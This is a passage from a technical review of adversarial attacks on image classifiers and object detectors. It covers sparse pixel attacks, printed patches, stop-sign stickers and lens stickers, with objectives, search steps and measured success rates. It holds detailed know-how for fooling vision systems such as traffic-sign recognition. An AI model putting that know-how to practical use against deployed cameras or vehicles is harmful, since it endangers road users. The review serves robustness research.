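| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks (strongest of four) | 50 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Changing ten pixels is enough to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 network on practically every image. Training against faint changes to every pixel gives little protection. All nine networks trained this way fall to between 3.1% and 11.8% accuracy when an attack changes 20 pixels. Only training against attacks that change a few pixels makes a large difference, and even the better of the two networks trained that way keeps just 58.0% accuracy.

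GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one point of it, on 17 of the 18 main settings. It was significantly stronger on eight and significantly weaker on one, the weakest L2-trained network in the table. On CIFAR-10, it also ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three of sparse-AutoAttack's component attacks in full.

A tester with enough computing time should still run both. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS fooled the networks on 455 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack succeeded on 263 that GRS missed. On the stronger of the two networks trained against sparse attacks, running both lowered robust accuracy to 56.3%. An earlier version of GRS, run for 23,000 steps, lowered it to 55.3%, so 58.0% is not a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy. Establishing a lower bound would require a proof, called a certificate.

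σ-zero's ranking depends on the test. Cinà and colleagues found that it beat Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and PGD0 in 17 of 18 settings when they limited the number of colour values an attack could change. But with a limit of 20 pixels, it left the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks with 19% to 37% accuracy, far more than GRS did. The difference in units probably explains part of the reversal, because σ-zero minimises the number of colour values it changes, regardless of how many pixels they are spread across.

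### What this implies for the saliency-map attack

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not run JSMA, so the following is an inference from its measurements. Like GRS, JSMA changes pixels by the full amount, but it follows its ranking strictly and keeps even changes that hurt the attack. If the top of the ranking is as unreliable for JSMA as it was on the ImageNet networks, JSMA will waste much of its budget on pixels that don't help.

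The measurements don't apply exactly to JSMA. They include no MNIST networks, and they come from images that had already withstood hundreds of steps, where the gradient may be less useful than at the start. JSMA also combines two sets of derivatives instead of using the margin's gradient. Its success rates of 87% to 97% on undefended MNIST networks show that derivatives can be good enough for attacking those networks. Still, the measurements are another reason not to treat JSMA's pixel counts as the fewest changes needed.

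Tests of similar attacks support the same conclusion. GreedyPixel changes pixels one at a time, in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image. With ten pixels changed, the undefended CIFAR-10 network had 36.8% robust accuracy against GreedyPixel and 0.1% against GRS.

Croce and colleagues tested a version of JSMA simplified to run on ImageNet. It repeatedly picks the pixel with the largest cross-entropy gradient and sets each channel to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign. When attacks could change 50 pixels, two undefended networks still classified 57.4% and 60.4% of images correctly under the simplified JSMA, compared with 1.8% and 4.2% under Sparse-RS. When attacks could change 150 pixels but had to produce a randomly chosen class, the simplified JSMA succeeded on 0.4% and 1.4% of images, and Sparse-RS on 98.2% and 95.6%. Some of the gap may come from the simplification,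 which drops both JSMA's search over pairs of pixels and its separate derivatives for the target class.

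## Printed patches and stickers on objects

An attacker who prints a patch or sticker cannot control the exact pixel values that reach the classifier, because printers shift some colours and cannot produce others, and cameras blur fine detail and add noise.

### What printing destroys

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often adversarial images still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs using the network's gradients, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and ran the cropped pictures through the same network. The destruction rate is the share of successfully attacked images, meaning those the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, that the network gets right again once they are printed and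 photographed. If an attack fools the network on 60 images and the network then gets 24 of the photographed versions right, the rate is 40%.

The attacks tested were FGSM, a many-step version of it, and a many-step attack that targeted the class the network considered least likely. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen images, and the perturbation budget is given on the 0-to-255 scale.

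| Attack | Budget | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Many-step | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many-step | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

The attack that was most effective on digital image files was the least effective once the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Printing also causes errors even without an attack. In the last row's test, the network classified only 71.6% of the photographed originals correctly, so the attack accounted for very little of the remaining error.

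Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the network after being photographed. When they used only images that the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the rate at a budget of 16 fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for FGSM, but rose from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack, which takes many steps. They suggest that many-step attacks often reach high confidence through fine adjustments that don't survive being photographed.

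In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the FGSM and ordinary many-step examples from fooling the classifier, while blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped as many as 80% to 90% of the many-step ones.

None of these attacks took the printer into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with versions of FGSM and PGD that computed the loss from the network's predictions on printed and photographed images. The plain attacks failed once printed, but the modified ones cut accuracy to zero in many cases. The modified attacks did poorly on the unprinted image files, which they had not been optimised for.

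### The argument from moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that most printed attacks fail on road signs because a car's camera sees each sign from many distances and angles. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole image.

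Researchers altered 100 cropped pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With a many-step attack, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the originals. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, as YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the originals. When the researchers drove towards larger prints fixed to a real stop sign, YOLO rarely misread the altered ones. They concluded that a car could usually identify a sign correctly by taking a majority vote over many frames.

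One FGSM attack, computed against a traffic-sign classifier, however, worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, probably because its pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues had also computed each perturbation for a single picture, so the search did not favour patterns that would work from other viewpoints. They ended by asking whether anyone could make an example that worked from most viewpoints.

### Expectation over transformation

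Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did this by putting the changing views into the search. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), chooses the altered image x′ that maximises

average over t of { log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) }.

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and d measures how different the original and altered versions look after that transformation. A larger λ makes the change less visible. The search works as follows:

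1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current altered image.
3. Compute the gradient for each result, working back through the transformation to the image.
4. Average the gradients and take a small step.
5. Return any value outside the valid range to its limit, then repeat with new transformations.

Suppose brightening one pixel changes the target class's log probability at a rate of 5 in a near view and −6 in a far view. An attack on the near view alone would brighten the pixel, but expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the two rates to −0.5 and darkens it slightly. If the rates were 3 and −1, the average would be 1, and EOT would brighten the pixel.

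For a solid object, the attacker changes the colour pattern on its surface, and the transformation renders the object in a random pose. For a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. To allow for errors in 3D printing, Athalye and colleagues also multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

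"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a printed turtle designed to look like a rifle to an ImageNet classifier. In 100 photographs taken from different positions around the turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82%, gave another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso got that label in 59% of photographs, another wrong label in 31% and the correct one in 10%.

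These results are better evidence against the argument about angle than against the one about distance. In the simulated views used to design the turtle, the farthest camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, while a car approaching a sign from 40 feet to 5 feet covers an eightfold range. Athalye and colleagues found that a larger set of transformations, such as a wider range of distances, generally requires a larger perturbation.

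### The adversarial patch

An adversarial patch gives up on hiding the change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replace a small region of the image completely and choose the patch p that maximises

average over x, l and t of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)),

where A pastes the patch into image x at place l after applying transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. Because the average covers many photographs, the same patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. The attacker need not touch the object or, as with a sticker on the lens, the camera.

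In the main demonstration, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

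A conspicuous patch can still work because many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and a person who notices the patch may take it for art. Brown and colleagues also disguised patches with a tie-dye pattern and found that they kept much of their effectiveness.

A patch's success depends on how much of the image it covers. Brown and colleagues pasted patches of different sizes into 400 random photographs per size and plotted the results without stating the percentages. A patch that must work in any image and at any position has to be much larger than a perturbation made for one image. Their patch still did far better than a picture of a real toaster. On a phone app whose network they had not used in training, the printed patch worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it.

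JSMA's perturbations are scattered single pixels fitted to one image, so they would probably survive printing much less well than a patch. When the camera moves to twice the distance, each block of four pixels merges into one, and a lone white pixel on black fades to a quarter of its brightness. A patch 20 pixels wide shrinks to 10 but keeps its larger shapes and colours. A small shift of the camera would also move JSMA's changed pixels away from the positions selected using the derivatives, whereas patch training includes such shifts.

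### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered real road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), minimises

λ‖M·r‖ + NPS + average over i of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·r), target).

The last term is the classifier's loss for the target class, averaged over pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because Eykholt and colleagues suspected that simulated views miss some physical effects. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation r to match the sign in each picture.

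M is a mask, a grid of ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere, so the attack cannot alter the background. Eykholt and colleagues chose the sticker positions by first running the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in the most vulnerable areas. They then put sticker shapes over those areas and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot make. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up the products. If a printer can make only two shades of grey, 0.1 and 0.9, a shade of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while 0.9 scores zero because one of its distances is zero.

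A year later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that the norm penalty left pixelated patterns that failed at a distance. They replaced it with a smoothness term, total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. From twice as far away, the first row blurs into an even grey, while the second keeps its dark and light halves.

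The 2017 attack targeted two small classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs plus American stop signs. In the laboratory, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road test, they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit.

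| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The 100% success rate in the laboratory comes from 15 photographs, one per position. Some of those successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the speed limit 37% confidence and the stop sign 31%. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With partly random crops, the rectangular stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still mislabelled the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

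### Whether detectors see the sign

A car has to find signs in a wider scene rather than in cropped pictures. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier with cropped input is a poor substitute for a detector. Cropping and resizing make near and far signs look almost the same, so the test removes much of the variation that the attack is said to survive. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern appears at a different place in the box each time. A detector also uses the sign's surroundings and takes in more pixels than the two classifiers, whose input was 32 by 32.

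Lu, Sibai and Fabry were among the researchers who wrote that no evidence yet showed that a physical object could fool a detector. Within two months, the three produced such evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They averaged the attack over frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs, then printed three patterns, each covering the whole sign. Faster R-CNN detected the signs with two of these patterns about as often as a smaller real sign nearby. It detected the sign with the third and most extreme pattern in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the real sign. Changes confined to a small part of the sign fooled the detector only occasionally, even in digital tests.

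The 2018 version of RP2 did better with stickers. It searched for a pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLO's boxes, placing and rotating the sign at random during the search. With two rectangular stickers on a real sign, YOLO missed the sign in 85.0% of indoor video frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones, filmed from 30 feet away and closer. Faster R-CNN, which the attack had not used, missed it in 58.9% of the indoor frames and 18.9% of the outdoor ones from the same videos. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN with printed stop signs, using changes that people would probably notice but that would not make them misread the sign.

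Physical patterns can therefore fool detectors, which Lu and colleagues had doubted. Their warning about the original tests still holds, because attacks that fooled a classifier on cropped pictures did not fool detectors. Eykholt and colleagues also found that the attack failed when poor light, long distance or a sharp angle hid the stickers' details.

The danger from an altered stop sign also depends on the rest of the car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs blow over and some junctions have none, so a car's control system must cope with missing stop signs anyway.

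### Results from 2025 and 2026

The basic method for making physical patches has changed little. *AdvScene* (2026) lists EOT, masks, total variation and the non-printability score as the common tools.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for one plain black or white rectangle that would work at the same place on any traffic sign. They tried every position and many sizes, using only the classifier's outputs. The best black sticker, 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, made the American classifier label a stop, a yield and a merge sign "pedestrian crossing", with an average confidence of 80%. The best white sticker failed on the yield sign. This is weak evidence of a universal attack, because they searched and tested on the same three Street View images and added the stickers digitally.

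A physical test from August 2026 shows that the older stickers still work on some newer networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of two RP2 bars on a real 35 mph speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary classifiers, including two transformers (a newer kind of network), classified the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and were right in 6 of 16 cases. Versions trained with the paper's defence were right in 12 of 16. The attack used other networks' gradients, so an attacker with access to the defended networks might do better.

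Early research on printable patches penalised colours that printers could not produce, while later work measures the colours they can produce. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) limited its patches to a measured range of inks and tested them on model vehicles photographed from above. The attack's success rate was 12.1% in simulation. The physical tests established only an upper limit of 13.3%, and their sample was too small to determine whether printing had weakened the attack.

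## The camera-sticker attack: lens model, search and results

A sticker on a camera's lens affects every picture the camera takes, whereas a sticker on a stop sign can mislead only the cameras that pass that sign. The attacker also never has to touch the objects in front of the camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) made lens stickers by printing a few small coloured dots on transparent film with an office laser printer. They describe their attack as the first real-world one to alter the camera instead of the object.

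The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel every object of one class, such as computer keyboards, as a chosen other class, such as "mouse". The attacker knows the network's weights and can put a sticker on the lens once, but cannot edit the image files or adjust the sticker between pictures. The sticker is therefore a universal perturbation, though it only has to work on one class. It must also be faint enough that someone looking at the pictures would ignore it.

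### How a lens turns a dot into a faint blur

A camera lens collects a cone of light from each point in the scene, across the full width of the aperture (the opening that admits light), and focuses it onto one pixel. An opaque dot on the front of the lens blocks only part of that cone, so the pixel gets darker but not black. The cones for nearby pixels pass through almost the same part of the glass, so the dot blocks some of their light too. In the picture, the dot therefore appears as a wide, faint spot instead of a small black one.

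Willson, Maimone and colleagues (2005), in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*, worked out the size and darkness of such spots for the cameras of NASA's Mars rovers. When a speck is smaller than the aperture, the width of the spot depends on the aperture and hardly at all on the speck. The speck's size determines how much light it blocks at the centre of the spot:

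share of light blocked = (diameter of speck / diameter of aperture)².

With an aperture of 2 mm, a speck 1 mm wide blocks 25% of the light, one of 0.5 mm about 6% and one of 0.25 mm less than 2%, yet the spots they leave in the image are about equally wide. To test the model, Willson and colleagues scattered particles of roughly those three sizes over a window in front of a lens and photographed a white target. With a 2.2 mm aperture, the spots were 191 to 203 pixels wide, and the model predicted 195. Halving the aperture roughly halved their width. The spots came in three degrees of darkness, as expected, but the particles varied too much in size to check the predicted darkness exactly.

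Li and colleagues saw the same effect with single red dots whose radii ranged from 0.011 to 0.025 inches (0.28 to 0.64 mm). Below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot made the spot in the image more transparent but no narrower. By the formula above, the smallest dot blocks about a fifth as much light as the largest. A finer printer would therefore not give the attacker smaller spots. The attacker also doesn't need translucent ink, because the lens already makes solid dots look translucent.

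The blur rules out most of the patterns that digital attacks use. *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2009) explains that dirt on a lens is so far out of focus that its effect changes only gradually across the picture. No arrangement of dots on a lens can therefore brighten one pixel and darken the next, as FGSM may, or turn a single pixel white, as JSMA may.

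### The formula for a dot

Li and colleagues describe each dot by alpha blending, a standard way of mixing a partly transparent layer with the picture beneath it. For the pixel in row i and column j,

new colour = (1 − α) × old colour + α × γ,

where α = α_max × exp(−d^β) and d = [(i − i_c)² + (j − j_c)²] / r².

The opacity α is the share of the new colour that comes from the dot. It depends on d, the squared distance from the dot's centre divided by the squared radius. The formula has these parameters:

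- γ is the colour of the dot, given as three numbers between 0 and 1;
- i_c and j_c are the row and column of its centre;
- α_max is the opacity at the centre, from 0 for an invisible dot to 1 for a solid one;
- r is the radius, the distance at which the opacity has fallen to 37% of its maximum;
- β is the falloff, which sets how sharp the edge is. A high value gives a flat disc with a crisp edge, and a low one gives a soft spot that fades gradually.

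A printed dot with a radius of 0.025 inches had a radius of about 40 pixels in the camera's picture. With r = 40, α_max = 0.3 and β = 1, the opacity at the centre is 0.30, because d is 0. At 40 pixels from the centre, d is 1 and the opacity is 0.3 × e⁻¹, or about 0.11. At 80 pixels, d is 4 and the opacity is 0.3 × e⁻⁴, or about 0.005.

If a red dot with colour (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) lies over a patch of blue sky with colour (0.60, 0.70, 0.90), the new red value at the dot's centre is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66. The table gives the values for all three channels.

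| Distance from centre | Opacity | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 40 pixels | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 80 pixels | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The sky turns a dull mauve at the dot's centre and looks untouched 80 pixels away. The dot would not change a pixel that is already its shade of red.

The formula also quantifies the loss of fine detail. In this example, the opacity changes by less than 0.007 from one pixel to the next, so two neighbouring pixels on an evenly coloured wall change by almost the same amount. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.031, FGSM can raise one pixel by 0.031 and lower its neighbour by the same amount, a difference of 0.062.

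To model several dots, the attacker applies the formula once per dot, each time to the previous result. Where the centres of two such dots coincide, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the original colour remains.

Alpha blending simplifies what a real lens does. Gu and colleagues modelled dirt as both dimming the scene and scattering stray light into the camera, and found that the amount of stray light depended on the lighting around the camera. In Li and colleagues' formula, a dot always adds the same colour, α × γ, so the formula is probably less accurate in lighting very different from that of the photographs used to fit it.

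### Fitting the formula to real dots

An attacker who could set every parameter freely would choose dots that nobody can make, or one solid dot that covers the whole picture. Li and colleagues avoided this by printing dots first and then finding the parameters that describe them:

1. Print one small dot on transparent film.
2. Fix the camera in place and photograph the same scene twice, first without the dot and then with it.
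3. Apply the formula to the clean photograph, and adjust the parameters until the result is as similar as possible to the photograph with the dot.

They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across two pictures and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. Written out, the third step is

maximise over θ: SSIM(π₀(x⁽⁰⁾; θ), x⁽¹⁾),

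where x⁽⁰⁾ is the clean photograph, x⁽¹⁾ is the one with the dot, θ stands for all the parameters and π₀ is the blending formula for one dot.

Gradient steps fail to find the answer from most starting points, even though the index and the formula both have derivatives. If the simulated dot is at the top left and the real one is at the bottom right, moving the simulated dot a few pixels makes the pictures no more alike, so the gradient gives no useful direction.

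Li and colleagues therefore started close to the answer. They knew roughly where each printed dot was. For its colour, they printed 50 colours and fitted a straight-line rule to each channel,

observed value = k × printed value + b,

which predicts the colour the camera will record from the colour sent to the printer. For radius, opacity and falloff, they started from values that produced a realistic-looking spot. They then adjusted one group of parameters at a time by gradient steps while holding the others still.

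After doing this for 50 dots in different colours and places, they fixed one radius, one maximum opacity and one falloff for all dots. They also cut the 50 colours to ten, chosen by how often one randomly placed dot of that colour made a ResNet classifier give a wrong label. The attacker can still choose each dot's colour from those ten, and its position, because a printer can put a dot anywhere on the film.

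This makes the later simulations more credible, since every dot the search can choose resembles one the camera has already photographed. But the frozen values were fitted to one combination of camera, printer and film. Willson and colleagues' results imply that a lens with half the aperture would give spots about half as wide and, for dots smaller than the aperture, up to four times as opaque. To repeat the fitting, an attacker would need a camera with the same optics as the victim's.

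### What the search maximises

The attacker has a set of pictures of the original class, such as photographs of keyboards, and looks for the dots that maximise

average over x of { L(π(x), original class) − L(π(x), target class) }.

Here π(x) is the picture x with all the dots blended in, and L is the network's loss when a given class counts as the right answer. A high first term means the network is no longer likely to output "keyboard", and a low second term means it is likely to output "mouse".

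If L is cross-entropy, each loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the difference is log(P_target / P_original). The two softmax probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving the target's logit minus the original class's logit. Suppose the network gives the original class, "keyboard", a probability of 0.6 and the target, "mouse", 0.1. The value is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. If the dots change the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, it rises to about 0.9.

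The objective ignores every class except these two. Dots that lift "mouse" above "keyboard" may still leave a third class on top, so the targeted attack fails. The objective also has no cap, so a picture in which the target already leads by 10 can keep raising the average even though it is already misclassified. The Carlini and Wagner attack gives no extra reward for a lead beyond κ. Without such a cap, the search may increase the lead on easy pictures instead of fooling the classifier on difficult ones.

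### The search for positions and colours

Gradient steps do badly here too. The objective has many separate peaks as a dot moves across the picture, and this time there is no photographed dot to suggest a starting point. Li and colleagues used a greedy search instead:

1. Start with every dot invisible.
2. Try the first dot at each point of a 45 by 45 grid, with points five pixels apart, in each of the ten colours. Keep the position and colour that give the highest value of the objective.
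3. Do the same for each of the other dots in turn, leaving the rest where they are.
4. Go through all the dots again, moving or recolouring any that can do better, until the objective stops improving.
5. Fine-tune the positions with gradient steps, which can move a dot between grid points. The colours stay as they are, because they come from a fixed list.

Step 2 takes 45 × 45 × 10 = 20,250 trials per dot, so one round for six dots takes 121,500. Testing every combination of six dots would take about 7 × 10²⁵ trials. The search picks the best-looking option at each step, as JSMA does, so it may miss a better combination. However, it can reverse an early choice, which JSMA cannot do, because the first dot may move once the others are in place.

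Each trial takes a lot of computation because the network has to classify a whole set of pictures. Li and colleagues optimised the keyboard sticker on 1,000 pictures. If every trial used all of them, a single round for six dots would require classifying about 120 million pictures, which would take about 34 hours at 1,000 pictures per second. The attacker runs the search once, in advance, and the finished sticker needs no further computation.

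Only the fine-tuning uses gradients. The rest of the search needs only the network's outputs, so an attacker without the weights could in principle run it on any system that returns scores, though most operators would notice 120 million queries. It would be more practical to design the sticker on a substitute model, but Li and colleagues designed and tested their stickers on the same network, so their results don't show whether this would work.

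### Results on image files

That network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, downloaded with the PyTorch software library and used without any defence. In the first tests, Li and colleagues used the fitted formula to add the dots to image files. The table gives the results for six dots, as percentages of the pictures. Without the dots, no picture received the target label.

| Original class and target | Correct without dots | Correct with dots | Target with dots | Another class with dots |
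|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard to mouse | 85 | 48 | 36 | 16 |
| Street sign to guitar pick | 64 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Street sign to 50 random targets (average) | 64 | 18 | 33 | 49 |
| 50 random classes to 50 random targets (average) | 74 | 42 | 31 | 27 |

The last row is the best evidence that the attack works in general, because its classes were not chosen for being easy. The success rate for keyboards and mice was only five points above the average for random pairs, although the two often appear in the same photograph, which might have made the attack easier.

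A sticker is still much weaker than a universal perturbation that can change every pixel independently. The faint patterns made by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels of most photographs, whereas a sticker with six dots left almost half of the keyboards correctly labelled. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the small set of patterns a sticker can produce.

They also varied the number of dots in the keyboard-to-mouse attack.

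| Number of dots | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures labelled "mouse" | 27.9% | 32.0% | 34.2% | 38.2% | 49.6% |

One well-placed dot is more than half as effective as ten. Going from seven dots to ten improves the attack more than going from one to seven, so using more than ten would probably improve it further.

The last figure in this table also appears in the paper's abstract, which reports that "physically-realizable attacks" make ImageNet classifiers output the chosen label 49.6% of the time. That result comes from simulating ten dots on image files. The simulated dots follow the formula fitted to real ones, so someone could print them. Li and colleagues limited their printed stickers to six dots because more would have been too noticeable. With six simulated dots, the figure is 36%.

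It is also unclear which pictures these percentages come from. Li and colleagues refer to the ImageNet test set, but its labels are not public, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) note in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. Researchers usually test on the validation set, which has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, so 50 of keyboards. Testing 50 pictures once can only give multiples of 2%, so the figures of 27.9% and 49.6% may come from a larger set or from several runs. If the set included pictures that the search had used to place the dots, the success rates would be too high.

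### Why 83% does not count

Li and colleagues also tried the attack without the physical restrictions. They ran PGD on all the parameters at once, allowing any colour, any opacity from 0 to 1, any falloff and any radius from 1 to 60 pixels. One resulting pattern made the network label 83% of street signs "projector".

People can still recognise the sign under this pattern, so it would count as an adversarial example by the standards of much previous work. But some of its dots are too opaque to go unnoticed, and it needs bright colours that a printed transparent sticker cannot produce. The 83% therefore applies to edited image files and does not measure what a sticker on a lens can achieve.

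It does give a rough idea of how much the optics limit the attacker. Attacks on the same class that were restricted to six printable dots reached their targets about a third of the time. The comparison is loose, because the targets differ and the 83% figure comes from a single example.

### Results through a real lens

For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed six-dot stickers, fixed them to a camera and filmed real objects from a range of angles and distances. They made five videos and classified 1,000 frames from each. The signs in the videos were stop signs, for which ImageNet's correct label is "street sign".

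| Object | Target | Correct frames | Target frames | Other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Street sign | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |
| All five | | 1,337 (26.7%) | 2,627 (52.5%) | 1,036 (20.7%) |

In all five videos, the classifier gave the target label more often than the correct one. A vote over many frames, which Lu and colleagues expected to protect cars from altered signs, fails against dots that are in every frame. It would have chosen the attacker's label each time.

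The two keyboard videos are less convincing than the other three. A space bar is part of a keyboard, and Kisel and colleagues use this pair to show that ImageNet's classes overlap. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) also lists the two among classes that often occur in the same picture. "Space bar" is therefore hardly a wrong answer for a keyboard, and the network might give it for some frames even without the sticker. "Mouse" is clearly wrong if no mouse is in view, but pictures in that class often include keyboards, so the network may associate the two. Leaving out both videos barely changes the totals. The other three have 51.9% target frames and 24.9% correct ones.

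The stickers succeeded more often on film than in simulation, with 54.8% against 36% for keyboard to mouse and 60.5% against 34% for street sign to guitar pick. This doesn't show that a real lens helps the attacker, because the ImageNet pictures show many different keyboards in many settings, while a video shows one object again and again. If that object happens to be easy to disguise, the success rate is higher across the whole video.

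For the same reason, 1,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate photographs. At 30 frames per second they last about half a minute, and each frame is nearly identical to the one before. The margin of error on the 54.8% would be about three percentage points if the frames were independent, but about 22 points if the video contained only 20 different views. The videos show that a printed sticker can produce a chosen wrong label through a real lens much of the time, but they don't give a reliable success rate for keyboards or signs in general.

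### The missing comparisons

Li and colleagues do not report how the network labelled the same objects through a clean lens, so the drop in accuracy that the stickers caused in the videos is unknown. The network would have mislabelled some frames even without the stickers, since it misclassified 15% of keyboards and 36% of street signs in unaltered ImageNet pictures, and unusual angles can cause further mistakes.

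Li and colleagues also report no test with six randomly placed dots, which would separate the effect of the chosen pattern from that of having any spots on the lens. They argue that the target labels already rule out chance. They are right about the frames that received the target label, because with 1,000 classes, random dots would hardly ever turn a stop sign into a guitar pick in 605 frames out of 1,000. But the argument doesn't cover the 20.7% of frames that received some other wrong label, and random dots might have caused many of those errors.

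The researchers chose the ten colours by measuring how often single, randomly placed dots caused errors, but they did not publish those rates. The rates would be useful to someone testing a camera system, because a network that fails with a few random dots is also vulnerable to ordinary dirt on the lens. Its owner should fix that before worrying about attackers.

All the results come from one undefended network whose weights the attacker had. The attack could work better or worse against an adversarially trained network, a different network design, or a detector that looks for objects within a wider scene. The sticker also has to be placed accurately, because the search assigns each dot a particular position in the picture. Someone who attaches it in a hurry, to a camera whose output they can't see, would probably do worse than researchers in a laboratory.

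### Whether anyone would notice

Li and colleagues write that the spots are visible in all the videos but that a person not looking for them would probably take them for dust. Elsewhere they call the perturbations "visually imperceptible", which their videos contradict. They did not test either description on people, although Papernot and colleagues had run such a test for altered digits. A useful study would show observers footage from clean, dusty and stickered lenses and ask which cameras someone had tampered with.

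The sticker may be easier to spot on the camera than in its pictures. Boloor, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?*, point out that a sheet of film over a lens is in plain view and that a quality check would probably find it. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), who use scratches for their own attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, add that a printed sticker has no innocent explanation, whereas a scratch looks like wear. These objections are stronger for a camera that someone inspects regularly than for one on a pole that nobody has cleaned for a year.

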